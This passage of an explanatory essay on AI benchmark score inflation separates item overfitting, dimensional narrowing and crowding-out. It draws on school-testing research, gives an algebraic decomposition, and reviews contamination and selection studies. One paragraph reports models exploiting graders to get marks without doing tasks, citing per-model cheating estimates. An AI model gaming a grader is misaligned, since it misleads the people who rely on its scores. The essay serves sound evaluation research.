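# Three causes of benchmark score inflation: item overfitting, dimensional narrowing and crowding-out

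## What a rising score is supposed to show

Score inflation is the part of a rise in a test score that doesn't reflect a rise in the ability the test is meant to measure. Education researchers have measured it since the early 1990s in schools where teachers feel pressure to raise results. It also affects AI benchmarks, the standard sets of questions and tasks developers use to compare their systems. A system may have learned the particular questions on a benchmark, improved only at the kind of task the benchmark contains, or made its gains at the expense of abilities that nobody tested. These causes are easy to confuse because each can produce the same rise on a leaderboard.

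### From a few items to a broad ability

An evaluation is a set of items, which are single questions or tasks, each with some way of marking the answer. The evaluation is fixed if its items stay the same while people develop systems against them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, describes a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly. People report that figure because they expect it to reflect something broader, such as reasoning or coding ability, which is called the target.

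The target is usually broader than any document that describes it. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, imagines an employer in the Virginia suburbs of Washington who hires people from Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia. The three jurisdictions long had different standards for school mathematics, but the employer expects the same competence from every recruit. A score is useful to the employer only as a sign of that competence.

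The measured slice is the part of the target from which the items come. In an example from the Stanford chapter, a benchmark for "coding ability" might contain only function-completion tasks in Python and leave out debugging, system design, documentation and code review. Such a benchmark lacks *content validity*. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which applies the vocabulary of psychological testing to language models, defines this as the extent to which the tasks represent all important aspects of the thing measured.

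Reading a score as a statement about the target therefore takes two steps, first from these 500 items to other items of the same kind, and then from that kind of item to the whole target. Adding items reduces the margin of error in the first step but does nothing for the second. A stable result doesn't prove much either. Stanford AIMS Lab describes an imaginary coding benchmark whose rankings barely change between runs, but whose items come from a popular tutorial site. The top models are those with that site in their training data, so the ranking reflects memory of specific solutions. Everyday reporting tends to leave out both steps, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers often present benchmark results as if they were synonymous with general capabilities.

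In school testing, Koretz describes the sampling behind most large tests as sparse and predictable from year to year. He draws on a study of state mathematics tests from 2006 to 2008. Over those three years, New York's eighth-grade test covered 58% of the state's standards, while the Massachusetts test for the same grade covered 90%. The range of items within a standard could also be narrow. One New York standard required pupils to apply percentages to taxes, interest, sale prices, commission and the like. Of the twelve items that tested it over five years, eleven gave a base amount and a percentage and asked for either the product or the base plus or minus the product.

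Koretz and Béguin (2010) describe such gaps more exactly in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*. They treat a test as a collection of performance elements, a deliberately vague term for anything in a pupil's performance that affects the score or the conclusion people draw from it. Each element has a test weight, which is the change in the score for a small change in performance on that element (mathematically, a partial derivative). Each also has an inference weight, which is its importance to the target. The test's design determines the test weights, but the inference weights are mostly vague because nobody writes them down in full. Performance on an element with a large inference weight and a test weight of zero can improve or decline without changing the score. A target as broad as mathematics has a great many such elements.

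### What pressure does to a sample

A test that samples only a small part of a subject can work well enough when nobody is trying to raise the score. Pupils who are good at one part of mathematics tend to be good at the others, so the tested part predicts the rest, and leaving parts out mainly adds measurement error. But that correlation holds across pupils at one point in time. Koretz and Béguin argue that once teachers concentrate on the tested parts, performance on them can change independently of the rest. A test that ranks pupils fairly this year may then badly misstate how much they improve over the next three years.

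A claim about improvement requires the gain to generalise. If two samples of items support the same conclusion about a target, a gain on one should show up, at least roughly, on the other. Koretz uses this to justify checking high-stakes results against a separate test that teachers have little reason to prepare for. He cautions that results on two tests can diverge for reasons other than inflation, such as one test matching the curriculum better, and that only a large divergence makes inflation likely.

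Optimisation pressure is how strongly a score influences development. It comes directly from training on the items or on similar tasks. It also comes from repeated selection, where a team tries many versions of a system and keeps the highest scorer, and from the stakes attached to the score. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) writes that laboratories promote new models with coding scores and companies use those scores to choose tools. Ganhotra also notes that OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, a prominent coding benchmark, only eighteen months after releasing it. The stakes can also extend to a whole field. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), poor results on a speech benchmark in 1987 helped cause a long slump in AI research, and a strong result on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, set off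 the deep learning boom in 2012.

Scores can become inflated even without formal rewards and penalties. In 1991, Koretz and three colleagues published the first empirical study to identify score inflation. Teachers in the school district they studied felt strong pressure to raise scores but faced no tangible sanctions.

### Lindquist's warning and Campbell's law

E. F. Lindquist, one of the main early developers of standardised achievement tests in the United States, raised this worry in 1951, before any of this evidence existed and when scores had few consequences for schools. He warned that continued use of a test would by itself weaken its correlation with the target, which he called the criterion. In a passage that Koretz quotes, he wrote that because high and low scores bring rewards and penalties, the behaviour on the test tends "to become the real objective of instruction", and teachers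 neglect the different behaviour that they ultimately want.

The psychologist Donald Campbell gave the idea its best-known general form, now called Campbell's law. The more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it should monitor. These two effects are separate, since an indicator can lose its accuracy without harming anything else, and Campbell himself spoke of "laws" in the plural. The usual citation is *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (Campbell, 1979), but according to a note in an earlier printing (Campbell, 1976), he had presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974. The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975.

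Campbell thought that achievement tests may well be valuable indicators under normal teaching aimed at general competence, but that when the scores become the goal, they lose that value and also distort the teaching. His examples, which a journal reprinted as Campbell (2011), include an experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors taught disadvantaged children and were paid according to each pupil's gain in test score. The contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test, and defended this by pointing out that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. He also described Soviet industry, where a nail factory with a target for total weight made the largest nails, a factory with a target for the number of items made the smallest, and goods that people needed more ran short.

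Campbell conceded that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. His examples involve different mechanisms, but he did not sort them that way. The Texarkana pupils had learned particular answers and perhaps nothing else. The nail factories did produce the measured tonnage or number of nails, and the harm came from what they stopped making. In education research, Koretz and his colleagues later distinguished reallocation, in which teachers shift time towards the tested parts of a subject, from coaching, in which they drill incidental details of the test. Reallocation can inflate the total score even when performance on each tested part is genuine, because the tested parts no longer represent the rest of the subject.

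### The same twenty points

Suppose a coding assistant is tested on a fixed set of 100 short Python programs, each with one bug to fix. Buyers read the score as a sign of how well the assistant helps with everyday programming, which is the target. Over a year, the score rises from 50 to 70.

Perhaps the 100 programs and their corrections were in the training data. In that case, the assistant would still fix only about 50 of 100 newly written bugs of the same kind. This is item overfitting, where the improvement is limited to the original test items.

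The developers may instead have trained the assistant on thousands of other short Python bugs, so that it now fixes about 70 of the new ones as well. That improvement is real and useful to anyone who fixes short Python bugs. But it is an example of dimensional narrowing, because the assistant is no better than before at designing a program, reviewing a colleague's change or working in another language. A buyer who expected 20 points' worth of help with all programming work will be disappointed.

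A worse possibility is that training on bug fixes used up time and computing power that would otherwise have gone partly into explaining code, so the assistant now explains code less well than it did a year ago. This is crowding-out, and its size depends on how good the explanations would have been without the push for a higher score. There could therefore be a loss even if the explanations were as good as before, because a system developed with similar resources but without that pressure might have improved at them.

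One round of development can involve all three causes, and the right measurements can show how much each contributed to a rise in the score. This matters because the remedies differ. A developer who suspects memorised answers can write new items and keep them secret, and if the suspicion is right, the score falls back to about 50. The assistant that trained on other short bugs still scores 70 on the secret items, because items written to the old specification are also short Python bugs. A developer who took that second 70 as proof of better programming in general would be wrong, and more confident than before the check. Items from the rest of programming expose the narrowing, but they give little protection against memorisation if their questions and answers are public. Neither secrecy nor a single wider test corrects crowding-out, because neither puts effort back into explanations. The developers'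 goals have to change, for example by putting less weight on the bug-fix score.

The effects of secrecy and coverage are easily confused in practice, too. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, released the fifth version of its composite index, 60% of which now rests on private test sets or held-out answers. The gap between the leading model and the best open-weights model (one whose parameters anybody can download) grew from 3 points to 12. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, attributes the change mostly to the removal of gains that developers had made by tuning to public questions. That may be right, but the same release also dropped three evaluations, added two, and gave much more weight to tasks in which a model works through many steps on its own. The open models may already have been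 weaker at work the old index hardly sampled. Because both changes were made at once, we can't tell which one widened the gap. The 12-point figure also counts a model whose weights were not yet available. The best model with released weights was 26 points behind the leader.

### Other reasons for a changed score

Reviews of benchmarking list many faults besides these three. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) covers about 100 studies and finds problems ranging from poor documentation to commercial incentives. Anyone dividing score inflation among the three causes first needs to rule out four other explanations for a higher score.

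The score may have risen because the system improved at everything the benchmark is meant to measure, in which case the rise is not inflation.

The score may have risen because the test conditions changed. A model runs inside a harness, which Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* describes as the surrounding software that assembles prompts, gives access to tools, manages memory and recovers from errors. A better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model, and so can more computation. IT之家 reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scores 23 points higher on the fifth version of the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum effort setting than at its low one, while the cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. That gain is larger than the entire rise in the coding assistant example.

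Selective reporting can make random variation look like a gain. If a score varies from run to run, the best of ten runs will usually be above the average, so a developer who publishes only the best will seem to have made progress. Koretz and Béguin mention a similar problem in schools, the manipulation of which pupils take the test. Campbell reports rumours that first tests were given in a way that kept scores low, so that the later gain would look larger.

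Finally, a system can exploit the grader, getting the marks without doing the task as intended. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has built a benchmark that measures how often models do this and related things. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports the center's estimates of the probability of cheating, which range from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. Exploiting the grader is hard to distinguish from real improvement on the measured slice. The fault is in the marking, so the higher score can persist on entirely new items as long as the same grader marks them.

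## An exact way to split a score gain

Even after a developer has ruled out a changed harness, selective reporting and a flawed grader, a score may have risen by more than the ability behind it. To divide the excess among item overfitting, dimensional narrowing and crowding-out, we need to describe the test and the target in the same terms. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton did this for school testing in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (2001). They set out a framework for meaningful and inflated gains, and used it to classify the ways teachers prepare pupils for a test. Koretz and Béguin restated the framework in 2010 with some light mathematics, and a little more algebra turns their version into an exact split.

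### Elements and their two weights

Each performance element has a test weight (its effect on the score) and an inference weight (its importance to the target), and these weights divide the elements into three sets. Tested elements matter to the target and affect the score, though not always in proportion to their importance. Koretz and Béguin describe a test that gave coordinate geometry far more weight than the state's standards suggested, because item writers often used it incidentally in algebra questions. Implicit elements matter to the target, but the test leaves them out. The remaining elements, such as ease with a particular question format or a pupil's memory of the answer to a specific question, affect the score but don't matter to the target.

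The two weights can differ widely. Koretz compares two of New York's eighth-grade algebra standards. One covered working out the angles formed when a line crosses parallel lines, and the other covered understanding that numerical information can take arithmetical, algebraic or graphical form. The curriculum document did not indicate that either mattered more, but over four years the state tested the angles standard six times and never tested the other. In the English tests for the same grade, questions about characters, plot and setting carried about 12% of the possible points over five years, while questions about the validity and accuracy of a text's claims carried about 2%.

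A test leaves out more than the standards it omits. Item writers can turn one standard into many different questions, so most of the relevant elements may go untested even if every standard appears on the test. Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, therefore argues that aligning a test with the curriculum does not by itself protect against inflation. In Education Week (2008), he compared a test to a political poll, which also draws conclusions about a large population from a small sample. Teachers under pressure have a strong incentive to concentrate on the sampled content, however well aligned the test is.

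### Reallocation and coaching

Teachers can raise scores in ways that supporters of testing hope for, by spending more time teaching, working harder or finding better methods, so that their pupils learn more of the subject. The framework distinguishes these from cheating, and from reallocation and coaching, which can inflate scores without anyone breaking a rule.

A teacher in New York might reallocate by dropping the lessons on different forms of numerical information and spending the time on angles, which carry more weight on the test. The test correctly measures the pupils' improvement at angles, but the total score is misleading as a measure of eighth-grade mathematics.

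Coaching, the drilling of incidental details, can make performance on a single element look better than it is. One preparation book for the Massachusetts tests pointed out that questions on the Pythagorean theorem generally have whole-number solutions, and advised pupils to memorise the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil who follows this advice can get the marks for the theorem and still be unable to find the longest side of a right triangle whose short sides measure 2 and 3.

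New York's seventh-grade test allowed a similar shortcut. Over four years it had five items on comparing numbers in scientific notation, and four of them listed four numbers with base 10 and asked for the largest. Koretz observes that pupils could pick the number with the largest exponent and break a tie by comparing the numbers in front, which wouldn't require knowing what an exponent is.

The border between the two is sometimes vague, as Koretz and Béguin admit. The Massachusetts book also taught that any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third, because this often came up on the test. Although the rule is good geometry, Koretz and Béguin would still count drilling it as coaching unless it is important enough to the target to deserve its own weight, ahead of the other facts about plane figures that the test could have used.

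### An imperfect match with the three causes

Coaching resembles item overfitting, and reallocation resembles dimensional narrowing. Neither match is exact, because the school framework classifies what teachers do, while the three causes describe what happens to abilities. In *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, Ho and Polikoff (2025) group both coaching and reallocation under narrowed curriculum, one of the unintended effects of testing they list.

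Reallocation can cause both narrowing and crowding-out. When the New York teacher moves an hour from another topic to angles, the pupils' improvement at angles is narrowing. If they also end up worse at the other topic than they would otherwise have been, that shortfall is crowding-out. Narrowing can also happen without reallocation. A developer who buys extra computing power and uses all of it on bug-fixing data takes nothing away from other abilities, but the gain is still confined to one part of programming.

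Coaching is harder to classify. A memorised answer to one question is useless on a new question, so it belongs with item overfitting. But the memorised ratios also work on new triangles, as long as item writers keep choosing triangles with convenient sides. Fresh items written to the old specification would therefore reproduce the gain, and it would look real. Koretz and Béguin cite some evidence that such similarities matter, from a study of questions on the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. The study found that mathematics items were generally easier when they shared both content and style with other items than when they shared only content.

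### The three terms

Koretz and Béguin do not divide inflation into separate amounts. The formula derived here is an extension of their framework, not a result from the testing literature. It uses these quantities, all on a scale from 0 to 100:

- S is the score on the fixed items.
- F is the score on fresh items of the same kind.
- m is the difference between them, S − F.
- U is the level of the unmeasured part of the target.
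- T is the level of the whole target.
- v is the unmeasured part's share of the target, from 0 to 1.

Two assumptions keep the algebra simple. The score is a weighted average of the elements, so an element's test weight stays the same however well a system performs. (Koretz and Béguin leave the rule for combining elements open.) Inside the measured slice, the test weights are also in the same proportions as the target's weights, so F can represent the whole slice. The target is then

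T = (1 − v)F + vU

With D for "change in", the score and the target change as follows:

DS = DF + Dm

DT = (1 − v)DF + vDU

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the score inflation:

DS − DT = Dm + v(DF − DU)

Inflation therefore has one part that disappears on fresh items, and another that comes from the gap between progress on the slice and progress elsewhere. That gap could have opened because the slice moved ahead or because the rest fell behind. Telling these apart requires one more quantity, U0, which is the level that the unmeasured part would have reached by the end of the period without the pressure to raise the score. DU0 is the change from the actual starting level to U0. Adding and subtracting it leaves the total unchanged:

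DS − DT = Dm + v(DF − DU0) + v(DU0 − DU)

The terms on the right are item overfitting, dimensional narrowing and crowding-out, in that order.

Researchers can't observe U0 directly, so they have to estimate it, for example from a comparison system built with similar resources but without the pressure. Ho and Polikoff describe the same reasoning in schools, where the effect of an accountability policy is the difference between its results and those of a policy with less testing or accountability.

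Working with changes also cancels any constant difference in difficulty between the fresh and fixed items. If the fresh items are 3 points harder at both dates, m is 3 points too high each time, but Dm is still correct.

### A worked example

Suppose another coding assistant's score on a fixed set of bug-fixing items rises from 60 to 80. On fresh items of the same kind, its score rises from 60 to 74. Short bug fixes make up 40% of the help that buyers want, so v is 0.6. On the other 60%, which includes designing programs and reviewing code, the assistant improves from 50 to 51. Without the push for a higher bug-fixing score, it would have reached 55.

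The target rises by 6.2 points, from 54 to 60.2, while the score rises by 20, so inflation is 13.8 points. Item overfitting accounts for 20 − 14 = 6 of those points, narrowing for 0.6 × (14 − 5) = 5.4, and crowding-out for 0.6 × (5 − 1) = 2.4.

Now suppose that design and review had fallen to 47, with everything else the same. The target would have gained only 3.8 points.

| | U rises from 50 to 51 | U falls from 50 to 47 |
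|---|---|---|
| Gain in score (DS) | 20 | 20 |
| Gain in target (DT) | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Score inflation | 13.8 | 16.2 |
| Item overfitting | 6 | 6 |
| Dimensional narrowing | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Crowding-out | 2.4 | 4.8 |

There is crowding-out in both columns. The assistant in the first column gained 1 point on design and review, but its score is 4 points lower than it could have been. A company that tested design and review at the start and end of the year would see the small gain and have no reason to suspect a loss. It would also attribute all 7.8 points of inflation from the gap between 14 and 1 to narrowing, because a before-and-after comparison contains no information about U0.

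The National Research Council's *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2011) gives a similar hypothetical example from schools, in which a test covers three-quarters of eighth-grade mathematics and teachers shift their time towards that part. According to the report, the remaining quarter would show "less improvement or decrease". Both outcomes are crowding-out, but only a decrease is visible without a comparison. The report adds that the untested quarter would typically contain the more demanding work, including the application of knowledge.

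The crowding-out term can also be negative. An assistant might learn something about design from practice at fixing bugs. If design and review had reached 58 instead of the expected 55, the term would be 0.6 × (5 − 8) = −1.8, and total inflation would be 9.6. The pressure would have improved the unmeasured part, and the narrowing term of 5.4 would overstate how far the gain was confined to the slice.

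### Trends that were already there

The formula is exact as arithmetic, but the pressure may not have caused everything in each term. The narrowing term is the most vulnerable to this problem because it includes any difference in growth between the slice and the rest of the target, even one that would have appeared without the pressure.

Such differences also arise when little is at stake. Koretz reports that in the 1970s, the scores of Iowa's eighth-graders on one standardised test fell nearly twice as fast as the same cohorts' scores on another test a grade later. He treats this as an unusually large case, but smaller ones are common. In *Using IRT DIF Methods to Evaluate the Validity of Score Gains*, Koretz and McCaffrey (2005) separate reactive from nonreactive changes in how test items function over time, a related attempt to avoid mistaking ordinary drift for a response to pressure.

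A comparison system developed without the pressure can help show how much of the narrowing term the pressure caused. Suppose that without it, the coding assistant would have gone from 60 to 66 on fresh bug-fixing items, gaining 6 points on the slice and 5 on the rest. That 1-point difference contributes 0.6 points to the narrowing term. The other 4.8 come from the 8 extra points the pressure produced on the slice. If bug fixing had always advanced much faster than design, most of the narrowing could come from a trend that predates the leaderboard.

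### Uneven weights inside the slice

The assumption of matching weights often fails, as it did with coordinate geometry. In the coding example, suppose that half of the items involve loops that stop too early or too late, but such bugs make up a quarter of the bug fixing that buyers need. The assistant gains 20 points on loop bugs and 8 on the others. Its average gain is 14 points under the test's equal weights, as already reported for F, but 11 under the buyers' weights.

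G is performance on the slice under the buyers' weights. Inflation has a further term, (1 − v)(DF − DG), which here is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. The target gains 5 points instead of 6.2, and inflation rises to 15. This term resembles narrowing, since every part of the gain is genuine and only the proportions are wrong. But it arises inside the tested material, so adding tests of design and review would not reveal it.

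Coaching on style is an extreme case of the same problem. The trick with the Pythagorean ratios has a positive test weight and an inference weight of zero. Suppose 4 of the assistant's 14 points on fresh items came from a similar habit, such as recognising how the benchmark's item writers usually hide a bug. The real improvement on the slice would then be 10 points, the target would have gained 4.6, and inflation would be 15.4. The three-term formula gives 13.8 because it includes those 4 points as real progress on the slice.

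Fresh items that vary in style as well as content can reveal the problem, but someone first has to decide which aspects of style matter to the target. Until the inference weights are fixed, whether a gain on the slice is real or coached is partly a matter of judgement.

### Percentages near the ceiling

A percentage point doesn't represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. If a system goes from 90% to 96% on the slice and from 50% to 60% on the rest, with no crowding-out, the narrowing term is negative because the slice gained fewer points. But the system eliminated 60% of its errors on the slice and only 20% elsewhere.

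Statistical models of tests often use log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers) instead. On that scale, the slice gains about 0.98 and the rest about 0.41, and the narrowing term becomes positive. The formula works on either scale if T is a weighted average on that scale, so the arithmetic is no reason to prefer one result to the other.

The ceiling also distorts the measure of item overfitting. A system that has memorised every fixed item scores 100 on them regardless of its ability. If its score on fresh items then improves from 70 to 90, m drops from 30 to 10. Dm is therefore −20, which looks like a large reduction in overfitting even though the system still has every fixed item memorised.

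Pass rates cause greater distortions. Ho and Polikoff write that the percentage of pupils rated "Proficient" became central to American accountability because it seems easy to interpret, despite its technical flaws. If 10 pupils out of 100 move from one point below the pass mark to one point above it, the pass rate rises by 10 percentage points and the average score by 0.2 points. Schools respond to this. The National Research Council reports that in Chicago the largest gains under accountability went to pupils in the middle of the range, while the top tenth gained little or nothing and the bottom fifth did not improve or declined. Splitting a gain in the pass rate would mix up progress in different skills with progress by different pupils.

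### What the reader takes the score to mean

The value of v depends on what people conclude from the score, so the same test can have several values of v. For the buyers in the worked example, v is 0.6 and inflation is 13.8 points. If the untested part were only a quarter of the target, as in the National Research Council's example, inflation would be 9.25 points for the same results. For a company that only wants fixes for short Python bugs, v is zero and inflation is just the 6 points from item overfitting.

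Reasonable people can disagree about what the target includes. Koretz cites research that found only modest overlap between the Common Core, curriculum standards that many American states adopted, and the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that schools rarely prepare for. A policymaker who treats the Common Core as all of school mathematics has decided, perhaps without noticing, that the NAEP content outside it doesn't matter. People who have long relied on NAEP trends may disagree.

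People also disagree about how much of a gain must carry over to the target. After Congress passed the No Child Left Behind Act, which tied federal education money to state testing, the board that governs NAEP asked a panel whether its test could serve as a check on the states' results. The panel concluded that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, because differences in format and difficulty could limit how closely the two tests agree. Koretz and Béguin object that this confuses the design of the state test with the target. Format is usually irrelevant to the target, so a gain that depends on format is a warning sign. By the panel's standard, the assistant's 6.2-point improvement in programming would confirm a 20-point rise in its score.

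Setting v to zero removes narrowing and crowding-out from the formula, but it doesn't restore what was lost, so an evaluation can be free of score inflation and still have harmful effects. Koretz notes that if a school moves time from an untested subject to mathematics, conclusions about mathematics remain sound, whether or not the change was a good idea. The pupils may still know less history, for example. They may also have lost something that schools seldom test, such as the curiosity, persistence or collaboration that the National Research Council mentions.

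Pressure to raise a score can also bring a benefit despite a good deal of inflation. Koretz regards reallocation within a subject as potentially desirable when it moves resources to the parts that matter more, and Koretz and Béguin accept that an accountability system with distortions can have a strongly positive net effect. In the worked example, the assistant would have reached 66 on bug fixing and 55 on the rest without the pressure, which puts the target at 59.4. With the pressure, the score was 80 and the target reached 60.2, so buyers were 0.8 points better off despite 13.8 points of inflation. In the version where design and review fell to 47, the score was also 80, but the target ended at 57.8 and buyers were 1.6 points worse off.

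Narrowing is legitimate if the score's users mainly want what it measures, or if they value the extra progress on the slice more than what they gave up elsewhere. They must also know that the gain is confined to the slice. The National Research Council considers it unreasonable to attach incentives to a narrow test and then blame teachers for narrowing their lessons to match. It is similarly unreasonable to blame a developer for narrowing when its customers buy based on one benchmark.

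### Three different kinds of fault

With item overfitting, people wrongly assume that the fixed items still represent others of their kind. Since v doesn't appear in this term, two people with completely different ideas of what "coding ability" means can agree on the term's size, provided they agree on what counts as an item of the same kind.

Dimensional narrowing is an error of inference. The assistant did become better at fixing bugs, but it doesn't follow that it improved equally at everything else. A narrower claim, such as "14 points better at short Python bugs", corrects the error without changing the assistant or the test.

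Crowding-out leaves the assistant's design and review skills 4 points below where they could have been, however broadly people define the target. Whether that loss also counts as score inflation depends on the definition.

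## Item overfitting, or gains that stop at the particular questions

Item overfitting, the term Dm in the formula, is a gain that disappears on new items of the same kind and difficulty. It is defined only by this result, so it covers any method that fits a system to particular questions. The most obvious is exposure, which means training the system on the questions. Repeatedly selecting among versions of a system by their scores on the same questions also inflates the score, even if no version was trained on them.

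### When questions leak into the training data

Language models learn from large collections of text, much of it from the web. Public benchmarks are also available there, so test items can end up in the training data. Researchers call this contamination. Its effect on a score depends on how many items leaked and how many of those the model would have answered correctly anyway.

Suppose 10% of a benchmark's items leaked, and a model answers all of those correctly but only 60% of the others. It scores 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 60 = 64, which is 4 points more than it would have scored without the leak. In general, the inflation is L(c − p), where L is the leaked share of the items, c is the model's accuracy on them, and p is the accuracy it would have had on them without the leak. A 10% leak adds only 1 point for a model that gets 90% of the other items right. A model at 60% can't gain 20 points from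 a leak unless at least half the benchmark leaked.

The value of c can be well below 100%, because a model may have memorised an item and still answer it no better than before. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, draws on earlier work by Magar and Schwartz that distinguishes memorisation from exploitation.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which covers 20 benchmarks, reports that some base models (models that have had only their initial training on raw text) can reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that don't appear in the prompt. Giving zero credit for those items substantially lowers some models' scores and changes the ranking. But it also penalises a model for items it could have solved by itself. In the example above, it would reduce the score from 64 to 54, 6 points below the model's real level. Leaving the leaked items out of the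 calculation would give the correct 60, provided they are about as difficult as the rest.

### Training on copies of the MATH test

Researchers can measure the effect of a leak by deliberately putting test questions in a model's training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) did this with MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics whose test set has 5,000 problems with worked solutions. They trained language models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns. The team trained a separate model for every combination of size and number of copies, using 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter.

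With 10 copies or fewer, the models scored close to the uncontaminated baseline. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. The team then reworded the test problems or changed their numbers, but not both. Accuracy on either version fell back to the baseline, and no model in the published results scored above 0.04%, so the whole gain was item overfitting.

However, the uncontaminated models also scored about 0%, because models this small can't do competition mathematics. The experiment was therefore unlikely to detect a modest improvement in reasoning, and a larger model might have learned something general from 5,000 worked solutions. The leaks were also heavy. At about 1.4 million tokens per copy, 100 copies of the test make up about 2% of the largest model's training text and a fifth of the smallest model's.

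The models' memorisation was fragile. MATH requires a model to write out a solution, and a single wrong token can stop it from reproducing the one it memorised. The team tested models whose training data contained 316 copies by raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, from 0 to 1. The largest model's accuracy fell by about 45% on problems with solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100% on those with solutions of 400 tokens. Far fewer copies can raise scores on a multiple-choice test, because the model only has to favour the right option.

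### Why the same leak can matter a lot or hardly at all

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) used questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. They left 10,000 questions out of the training data and inserted others between 4 and 144 times. A model with 1.6 billion parameters scored 52% on the questions left out, 68% on those inserted 4 times, 82% on those inserted 12 times, and 95% on those inserted 144 times.

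That model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that researchers call Chinchilla-optimal after a 2022 model. Many recent models train on ten or more times as much text, and the team found that more clean text weakened the effect. For a model with 124 million parameters, 12 copies raised the score by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount. At 15 times the Chinchilla amount, the team detected no benefit.

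The reason is that the model forgets the leaked questions as training continues. In another run, the team put all of them into one early stretch of training. After five more Chinchilla amounts of new text, even the questions that the model had seen 144 times gave it no advantage. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found that more copies had a stronger effect and that the effect faded with further training.

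Bordt and his co-authors also tested a larger model, OLMo-7B, by inserting four copies of four benchmarks partway through its training. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, but the model lost 87% of that gain after 13% of the remaining training. Llama 3 405B was too large for such an experiment, so they could only estimate forgetting from its training settings. They concluded that the model had probably forgotten the first 10% of its data, but this gives little information about a leak in the other 90%.

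*The Contamination Paradox* offers a simple way to reconcile strong effects in small experiments with weak ones in heavily trained models. How much a model memorises a test depends on its capacity (its number of parameters) and its incentive (how much memorising the test would reduce its error in predicting the training text). The paper measures the dose of a leak as the test's share of all training tokens. The MATH models that reached the ceiling had a dose of 2% or more. Bordt's team calculated that inserting 10,000 questions once into the training data of a model with 774 million parameters gave a dose of about 0.003%.

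Overfitting depends on when questions appear in training as well as how often. Bordt and colleagues found the most overfitting on questions spread evenly through training, more than on questions concentrated near the end. Forgetting was also incomplete when a model kept training on the same 100 million tokens instead of new text. Many websites copy questions from famous benchmarks, so those questions are probably spread evenly through training too.

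A leak late in training is harder to forget because little clean text follows it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish in full. In a dataset for reinforcement learning, one of the later stages of training, they found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had reported results on that benchmark and has since corrected the error. Forgetting is therefore a reason to doubt that every leak inflates a score, but not a reason to assume that a large model is unaffected.

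### Picking the best of twenty

Repeated selection works through chance. Suppose a team builds 20 variants of a system that are all equally good, so that each would get 75% of questions right in the long run. The team tests them on the same 500 items. A typical variant's score will differ from 75% by about one standard error, which is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 500) = 1.94 percentage points

If the variants' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will on average score about 1.87 standard errors, or 3.6 points, above 75%. The team announces a score of 78.6%, but the winner gets 75% on fresh items. No variant memorised anything, so searching the training data would not reveal the problem.

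Variants of one system usually fail on many of the same items, which reduces the apparent gain from choosing the highest scorer. If all 20 missed the same 125 questions, every one would score 75% and choosing among them would add nothing. The 3.6-point gain assumes that the variants' errors are independent. If the errors of any two variants have correlation r, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it to 1.8 points.

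Real variants also differ in quality, and selection helps find the good ones. If their true abilities vary with a standard deviation of 2 points and their errors are independent, the winner will look about 5.2 points better than average. Roughly 2.7 of those points are real, and the other 2.5 disappear on fresh items. The team is right to choose the winner, but it needs different items to measure the winner's ability.

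The size of the test matters more than the number of attempts. Trying 100 variants instead of 20 raises the apparent gain only from 3.6 points to 4.9. With 20 variants, the apparent gain would be about 14 points on a test of 30 items and less than 0.4 points on a test of 50,000.

Selecting items that a model previously failed can create a similar illusion. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) trained a model over several rounds on tasks it proposed itself, then tested it on a fresh exam of 2,340 programs. The original model solved 194 of them. After one round of training, accuracy on those 194 fell by 37 points, while accuracy on the programs it had missed rose by 3.8 points. The gain across the whole exam was about 0.4 points. Testing only the earlier failures would have shown a 3.8-point improvement, most of it due to chance. The paper concludes that the first round's apparent gain on its original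 exam came largely from such selection. Later rounds brought real progress, and by the third, accuracy on the programs originally missed had risen by 11.9 points.

### ImageNet, Kaggle and GSM1k

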